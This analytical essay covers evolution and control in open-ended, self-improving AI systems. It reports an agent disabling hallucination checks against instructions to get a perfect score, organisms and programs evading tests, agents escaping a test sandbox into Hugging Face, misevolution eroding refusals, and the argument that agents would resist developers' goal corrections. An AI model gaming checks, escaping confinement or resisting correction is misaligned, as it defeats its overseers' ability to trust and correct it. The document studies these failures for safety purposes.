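Even a good test is more likely to let a dangerous candidate through as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a test catches 99.9% of dangerous candidates. If a system produces ten dangerous candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 1%. If it produces 10,000, about ten will pass on average, and at least one almost certainly will. A dog breeder can tolerate an occasional aggressive puppy, but controlling the average is not enough when a single candidate could cause irreversible harm.

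Selection can also change traits that nobody selected for. The foxes bred for tameness also changed in appearance. Developers who select agents for high test scores may likewise get other traits that go with high scores, such as skill at exploiting weaknesses in the test.

Premise 3 is false as a general rule, since people control many things they can't predict in detail. A narrower, more defensible version is that selection can't prevent irreversible harm if nobody can recognise the danger beforehand.

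### The danger of trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that an asymptotically optimal agent must "try everything" infinitely often. Such an agent eventually does about as well as possible in every environment in a very broad class, without knowing in advance which one it is in.

Suppose an agent earns 0.6 points per step, out of a possible 1, and has never pressed a certain red button. Pressing it would raise the agent's earnings to 0.9 in one possible environment and destroy the agent in another. Both environments fit everything the agent has seen. To become optimal in the first, the agent must eventually press the button, so it will also press it in the second. One harmless press doesn't show that later presses will be safe, because the button's effect might change.

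The agent therefore eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become inaccessible, which roughly means that the agent can no longer bring it about. For example, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that has lost this ability as incapacitated, though they note that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. Similarly, an agent that is able to start a laboratory fire eventually either starts one or loses the ability to.

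The theorem relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption, which is roughly that the agent's prospects never settle close to the maximum reward. An agent that could count on 0.999 points per step forever would have almost nothing to gain from the button and could ignore it. People could in principle guarantee an agent such rewards, but it could then stop exploring, which would effectively freeze its behaviour. The results hold without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents that existed at the time.

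The agent needs to keep exploring whether or not it chooses its experiments at random, as with the Lai–Robbins bound for bandits. But few real systems need to be optimal in every possible environment. A cook can do excellent work without tasting bleach, because other people have told her what it does. Developers can likewise give an agent prior knowledge, forbid some actions or require a person to approve them. The agent then loses its guarantee of optimality, since it might never discover that a forbidden action was the best one.

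The theorem shows that protecting an agent from fatal experiments may mean giving up some improvements, and that the protection depends on someone else knowing which experiments are fatal. It concerns an unlimited future, so it can't show that a particular agent will cause a disaster within ten years.

### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that creativity and control are in tension because developers influence an open-ended search only indirectly. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who hopes to evolve intelligence might reward only survival and reproduction, then wait to see whether intelligence appears. The resulting agents may have aims that match neither the developer's hopes nor the rewards. Hunger, for example, helped people's ancestors get enough energy, but it contributes to obesity where food is plentiful.

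Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such mismatch as a failure. They argue that much of what people value, including justice and creativity, exists because people do more than maximise their number of offspring. So it might be desirable for artificial agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, whereas much AI safety work tries to tie agents closely to a chosen objective. The human example is only mildly reassuring, however, because humans themselves are judging that their departure from evolution's incentives turned out well.

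To illustrate the trade-off, they imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including discoveries that help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which probably slows progress severely. The comparison makes the trade-off plausible but doesn't measure it.

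They offer few confident recommendations, but they propose experiments that would test premises 2 and 3:

- Run an open-ended search for a while, split it into several runs with different random seeds, and measure how far the runs diverge.
- Try to fill chosen cells of a MAP-Elites grid with good candidates without ever finding high-scoring ones for a list of forbidden cells.
- Train a controller to set the incentives of an open-ended search so that the search produces agents that meet a fully specified goal.

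If the runs in the first experiment usually ended with similar results, people could predict the broad outcome of a search without predicting its steps. The other two experiments would test whether people can steer a search by changing what it rewards.

Hughes and colleagues think that an open-ended system has to be controllable to be useful. They write that such systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design" and often have no well-defined objective for people to adjust. If the artifacts a system produces become too complicated to understand, people can no longer give informed guidance. People also stop learning from the artifacts, so for them the system is no longer open-ended. Such a system working on mathematics might, for instance, end up producing obscure theorems that nobody wants.

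Hughes and colleagues therefore propose systems that explain their discoveries or teach their observers, take guidance from human feedback, and alert people to unexpected results. They consider it an open problem to direct a system towards a goal while keeping it open-ended. Learnability helps because it means people can come to understand what the system does, but they may have to watch it for some time first, and by then a dangerous artifact may already be in use.

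In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Sheth and colleagues want researchers to address these risks before anyone deploys open-ended agents widely. They describe a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They support this claim with examples, not a proof, and it can hold only for systems that already make the best possible trade-off among the three. A team that replaced a slow, unreliable safety test with a faster, more accurate one could gain speed and safety without losing novelty.

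They don't call for limits on creativity everywhere, since fields such as art and games can tolerate more exploration than fields such as drug discovery. They propose measures such as repeated safety evaluation, limits on how much successive artifacts may differ, and overseers that evolve alongside the system.

If such an overseer is open-ended, however, the argument that open-ended systems are unpredictable applies to it too. *Deconfusing AI and Evolution* makes a similar objection, that a controller capable enough to control an autonomous AI would need another controller, and so on without end. A fixed overseer avoids this regress but might not recognise new dangers. The regress isn't inevitable, because checking a result can be much simpler than producing it. For example, a short, unchanging program can check every step of a formal proof that took a far more complicated system years to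 find.

### Whether exact copying prevents evolution

*Deconfusing AI and Evolution* also argues that a fully autonomous AI, meaning one that can maintain itself, including its hardware, without people, would evolve regardless of its designers' intentions. Such an AI's parts wear out and need replacing, and its code changes as it learns. Some variants of the parts and code will last longer or spread further than others, even if their effects endanger people. The post argues that no built-in controller could detect and correct all these effects in a complicated world.

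Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In a reply quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that this argument "is not compelling as it stands".

Eliezer Yudkowsky questioned whether evolution is inevitable in a 2007 essay, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had argued that Darwinian evolution could no more be eliminated than gravity, because competitors with limited resources would always face selection. Yudkowsky's reply draws on the Price equation. According to a summary published with a rerun of the essay, selection can accumulate large changes only with accurate inheritance, a continuing supply of new variation, and a correlation between trait and fitness that lasts for many generations. Competition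 alone doesn't provide these conditions.

Exact copying would remove the variation that evolution needs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) discusses how to design self-replicating machines that can't evolve out of control.

A checksum brings software very close to perfect copying. It is a short number that a program calculates from a file. After copying the file, the computer calculates the number again and makes a new copy if the two don't match. Suppose a file has a trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of changing during copying. These figures are only illustrative. A copy then has one error on average, and the chance that it has none is

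(1 − 10⁻¹²)^(10¹²) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

so the computer needs about 2.7 attempts per correct copy. If a checksum has b bits and behaves like a random number, a damaged copy passes with probability 2⁻ᵇ. For every correct copy there are about 1.7 damaged ones, so the share of accepted copies that contain an error is about 1.7 × 2⁻ᵇ.

| Method | Accepted copies with an error |
|---|---|
| No checksum | 63% |
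| 32-bit checksum | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| 256-bit checksum | about 1 in 10⁷⁷ |

With the 256-bit checksum, a computer that made a trillion copies a second for a trillion years would almost certainly never accept a damaged one. Faults in the checking equipment would be a much greater risk than an accidental match.

Error-correcting codes go further by repairing damaged files. *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually*, another LessWrong page, gives the example of storing a message in twice as many bits as it needs, so that it survives if at most half of them are corrupted. That limit is reachable only if the computer knows which parts are damaged. Otherwise, the best codes of this size can repair damage to only about a quarter of the file.

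Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable agent would try to protect its goals from change. An agent that wants to make paperclips would expect to make fewer if it came to want staples instead, so it has a reason to prevent the change. It might use checksums on its own code without being told to.

If Omohundro is right, evolutionary drift becomes less of a problem, but mistakes in an agent's goals become harder to correct. An agent that protects its goals from drift would have the same reason to resist developers who tried to fix them, and exact copying would preserve any mistakes. His argument assumes that the agent has stable goals and understands how a change would affect them, which may not be true of every capable system.

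### How variation returns

Developers bring back variation when they retrain or edit a model, even if they copy every version without error. A checksum shows whether a copy matches its original, but it doesn't measure the original's quality. Developers calculate a new checksum each time they retrain a model. If they adapt one model for five customers, they have five different models, each of which they can copy perfectly.

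*Deconfusing AI and Evolution* accepts, in a reply to a comment, that a computer can easily correct a flipped bit by comparing it with a reference copy. But it asks what would count as an error in a network that keeps learning, since no reference copy shows what the network should have learned. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a proposal for self-replicating machines on the Moon, treats copying and learning as separate problems, recommending error correction to prevent evolution and fixed neural weights to prevent learning.

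Physical machines can also pass on differences that aren't in their instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the example of a faulty robot arm that builds other arms with the same fault, although the blueprint hasn't changed. A checksum on the blueprint would miss the fault, but measuring the finished arms might catch it.

Agents running the same program can behave differently if they have different users or tools. These differences matter to evolution only if something passes them on. An agent's successors can inherit what it learned if they read notes it left. If every agent starts from the same file and leaves nothing behind, the differences disappear when the agents stop.

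Even inherited variation doesn't guarantee rapid evolution. One commenter on *Deconfusing AI and Evolution* expects selection to be so weak, and a superintelligent AI to be so good at preventing errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun dies. The author replies that evolution would be much faster in such systems than in nature, but he leaves others to calculate the rates.

How long a faster-spreading variant takes to become common depends on how often the system replaces its copies. Suppose one copy in a million is a variant that spreads 1% faster per generation than the others. It will make up half the population after about 1,390 generations. That takes less than four years if the copies are programs replaced daily, but about 7,000 years if they are machines that last five years each. In either case, a supervisor could stop the variant from spreading by removing 1%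 of its copies each generation, if she could identify them.

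## Observed failures of control and ways to limit variation

To remove unwanted variants, a supervisor needs a test that identifies them. But any variant that passes survives, even if it passes for the wrong reason, so the test becomes part of the selection process.

### Organisms that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the Avida experiment on EQU, ran into this problem when he tried to stop digital organisms from copying themselves faster. He wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations without their also speeding up. Whenever a mutation occurred, his software paused the run, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

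Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. The software therefore detected no improvement and did not remove them.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performs such a task half the time has a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, during the run, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

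These organisms evaded the test without any plan to deceive. Mutation kept producing different organisms, and the test removed only the fast ones it could detect. A lower mutation rate would probably have only delayed this outcome, because the loophole was in the selection rule.

Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment that used evolution to repair faulty programs. The scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores but were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring program gave every candidate full marks. The covariance between score and any trait in the Price equation was then zero, so one variant had ended selection for the whole population.

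Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 that researchers sent in, so the collection can't show how often digital evolution produces such surprises. They believe, however, that the most common surprise is a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

### A perfect score on hallucination

Guided variation can exploit a bad measure too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, where coding agents edit their own code, the underlying language model sometimes hallucinated tool use. When its input was very long, it would write out a command and a made-up result without running anything. In one log, its output listed six tests as passed when it had run none.

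Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Whenever an agent actually used a tool, its code put special markers in the log. If the model wrote those markers in its own text, it was imitating a tool call, and a checking program counted this as a hallucination. Each agent attempted three coding tasks. On each task, it could score up to 1 point for avoiding hallucinations. If it avoided them, it could score up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model.

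The best honest agent in 150 iterations averaged 1.67 out of 2. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting invented tool results from the model's output. Another agent reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the checking program would find nothing even if the model kept inventing results.

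The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the program. A comment in the edited code calls the change a switch to a "structured format". The agent may have been aiming at the score, or it may have made a tidy-looking edit that happened to score well. A search that selects by score will favour the edit in either case.

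In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues write that they found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents. The two reports are compatible if "harmful" means causing damage outside the experiment, since a false score in a sealed environment hurts nobody. But the agent ignored an instruction and disabled a check, which would be dangerous if the check guarded against something worse. Nobody could have detected this from the score alone, because the score was perfect.

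### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that improve themselves also become less safe. They called such unintended change "misevolution" and looked for it in agents that retrain their own model, build up a memory, make tools or rearrange the steps in their workflow.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its input. In the workflow experiment, an automated search spent 20 iterations improving the way another model solved coding exercises. The last column shows the results after the researchers added a short instruction telling the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

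| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful program succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful program succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the remaining cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The instructions recovered only about 20–38% of what the agents had lost.

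The improved workflow included a small process of variation and selection, in which the model wrote three answers independently and a further step combined them or selected from them. This step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request may also be the most dangerous. In one example, it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

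Safety declined gradually in some cases and abruptly in others. When models retrained for 200 steps on coding tasks they had set themselves, their safety scores fell gradually, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a simulated customer-service job, however, an agent with a memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds and then deteriorated abruptly by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began treating refunds as a way to earn ratings. Testing an agent every few weeks might catch a gradual decline in time but miss a sudden one.

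Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models memories of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. The models then acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without the memories. But the researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often agents form such misleading memories themselves.

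To test tool creation and reuse, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and could lead the agent to write a tool, and the second made careless reuse of that tool risky. Across eight models, 56% to 76% of trials ended unsafely, with an average of 65.5%. The tool itself was flawed in 34.5% of trials, and in another 31% the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. Exact copying would not have prevented either problem.

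These changes were mostly deliberate edits or lessons from experience, and none depended on copying errors. Shao and colleagues ran most of the tests at a temperature of 0.1, so random word choice probably explains little of the harm. The harm more likely arose because the agents were improving at coding or earning ratings, and neither goal rewarded refusing harmful requests.

In one case from the 2026 Hyperagents experiments, the measure did help correct a failure. Zhang and colleagues describe a paper-review agent that had drifted into accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time, about chance. The system had written code to detect this kind of bias, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. The system could detect the drift because the researchers kept comparing the agent's decisions with those of real conferences.

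### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published reports on the incident in August. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

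This resembles the cases in which agents or programs exploited a score. But a case report can't show whether exploration or a badly set goal was responsible, because the agents were exploring and pursuing a score at the same time. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to repeat the test in a sealed copy of the environment, changing only the goal in some runs and only the amount of exploration in others.

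### Freezing the weights

Developers can stop changing a model's weights when they release it, so that everyone uses the version they tested. The model then can't learn from use, and any fault stays until the next version. Shao and colleagues' results support this safeguard, since every model they compared before and after retraining became less safe.

But an agent can still change a lot when its model is frozen. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its benchmark score without changing any weights, and the coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points because of a few pages of notes. To prevent such changes, developers would also have to freeze the agent's memory, tools and code, which would end its improvement after release.

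### Fixing the evaluator and the choice of parents

In the main Hyperagents experiments, agents could rewrite the way they made improvements, but not the tests or the rule for choosing which agents became parents. Zhang and colleagues say that this restriction makes the experiments safer and more stable but prevents the system from modifying every part of itself.

They measured part of that loss in a side experiment that let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The table gives the average test score on paper review and robot reward design over five runs, with its 95% confidence interval.

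| How the system chose parents | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| By a rule that agents could edit, at first random | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| By the researchers' fixed rule | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so keeping the rule fixed had no measurable disadvantage here. The experiment didn't measure safety, so it can't show that a fixed rule is safer. In every run with an editable rule, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound rule, which calculates when to explore.

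Preventing a system from changing its evaluator works only if the system also can't change anything the evaluator depends on. In the hallucination experiment, the agents couldn't edit the checking program, but they could edit the code that wrote the markers it looked for. The program that deleted the answer files exploited the same weakness.

A fixed evaluator may also limit how long improvement lasts. Zhang and colleagues report that their hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations and suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be part of the reason. If developers replace the tests to keep improvement going, they have to check each new test for loopholes.

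### Sandboxes and time limits

The hyperagents ran in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. They had no general access to outside networks, and their time, memory and computing power were limited. This protection also kept the agents from learning from real users or the internet, and any improvement that needed more time than the limit allowed was lost.

The main evidence for sandboxes is that these experiments caused no reported damage outside their sandboxes. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the agents may not have done any damage without a sandbox either. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that confinement can fail. The immune system's confinement of mutation to antibody genes also sometimes fails, which can lead to cancer.

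A sandbox doesn't stop unwanted variants from arising, and the agent that removed the markers was in a sandbox when it did so. Time limits can also have loopholes. Lehman and colleagues describe a project that limited how much processor time an evolved program could use, and evolution produced programs that slept forever, using almost no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

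### Lineage records

The Darwin Gödel Machine records each agent's parent and the changes to its code, so people can trace a fault to a particular edit and return to an earlier version. Keeping these records requires little apart from storage and doesn't restrict what the system can try.

Ofria's experiment is the best evidence that such records help, since tracking lines of descent worked after two versions of his test had failed. But he knew exactly what to look for, and his software could measure it and respond automatically. When the danger is an unfamiliar kind of edit, someone has to read the record and understand it.

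Human review becomes harder as systems speed up. A Darwin Gödel Machine run produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day, which one person could review. A system a thousand times faster would produce nearly 6,000 a day. "Hyperagents" (Zhang et al.) warns that self-improving systems could eventually change far faster than people can audit them.

### Review before a change is kept

Reviewers can also examine each change before the system adopts it. Shao and colleagues propose scanning every new tool for known weaknesses, then having a language model check it again before each reuse in a new setting. They haven't tested this proposal, but they tested a simpler form of review. They hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the 371 samples. When the researchers told the same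 model to assess safety first, it refused 69.0%.

This is a large improvement, but nearly a third of the malicious samples still got through, which is too many for an agent that keeps collecting tools.

Review slows improvement, and a stricter reviewer will probably reject more useful changes along with the harmful ones. In Avida, some mutations that made organisms worse were steps towards EQU, and a reviewer who rejected every loss of fitness would have blocked them. Ofria's original test was also a review of changes before they were kept. Repeated use of the same imperfect test can favour variants that evade it.

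In September 2026, OpenAI took the position that safety cases should precede further frontier reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Because the new model wouldn't exist yet, developers couldn't inspect it and would have to show that their containment and monitoring could cope with behaviour they hadn't predicted. Runs would be delayed whenever the argument wasn't ready, and the argument could still be wrong about what training would produce.

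### Making altered instructions unusable

Another approach is to make sure that altered copies don't work. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, drew up guidelines after a 1999 workshop on machines that could build products with molecular precision, possibly including copies of themselves. One guideline recommends that a self-copying machine encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error randomises the blueprint.

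Suppose the blueprint has a million bits, and one bit of the encrypted version flips during copying. If the encryption mixes the whole blueprint together, about half the bits will be wrong after decryption. With some common encryption methods, the flipped bit would scramble only a short block or change only one bit, and the machine might still work.

If a self-copying machine's blueprint is not encrypted, a one-bit error in it can produce a slightly different machine that still copies itself, like von Neumann's automaton with the altered device F′. When the blueprint is encrypted so that changing one bit scrambles the whole decrypted result, nearly every error produces a random blueprint. Almost no random blueprint describes a working machine, so selection has almost no working mutants to act on.

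*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a checksum that would serve a similar purpose to encrypting the blueprint. If the checksum is wrong, the machine stops building, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. A fault in the checking mechanism could let a mutant through, whereas encryption needs no separate check to make an altered blueprint useless.

Both methods eliminate beneficial mutations along with harmful ones. Freitas and Merkle also argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that machines designed not to evolve should be simpler and less capable than von Neumann's automaton, which was meant to be able to build almost anything.

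Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes a design for a self-copying machine that carries no blueprint. It receives encrypted instructions by broadcast, so it can't copy itself once the broadcast stops. Jacobstein argues that manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves independently.

The case for these designs is theoretical, since nobody had built such machines to test them on. Like a checksum, encryption wouldn't stop a faulty robot arm from passing on its fault. It also wouldn't prevent deliberate changes, since anyone with the key could revise the blueprint and encrypt it again. A self-improving agent has to read and edit its own code, so blocking that access to prevent bad changes would also prevent good ones.
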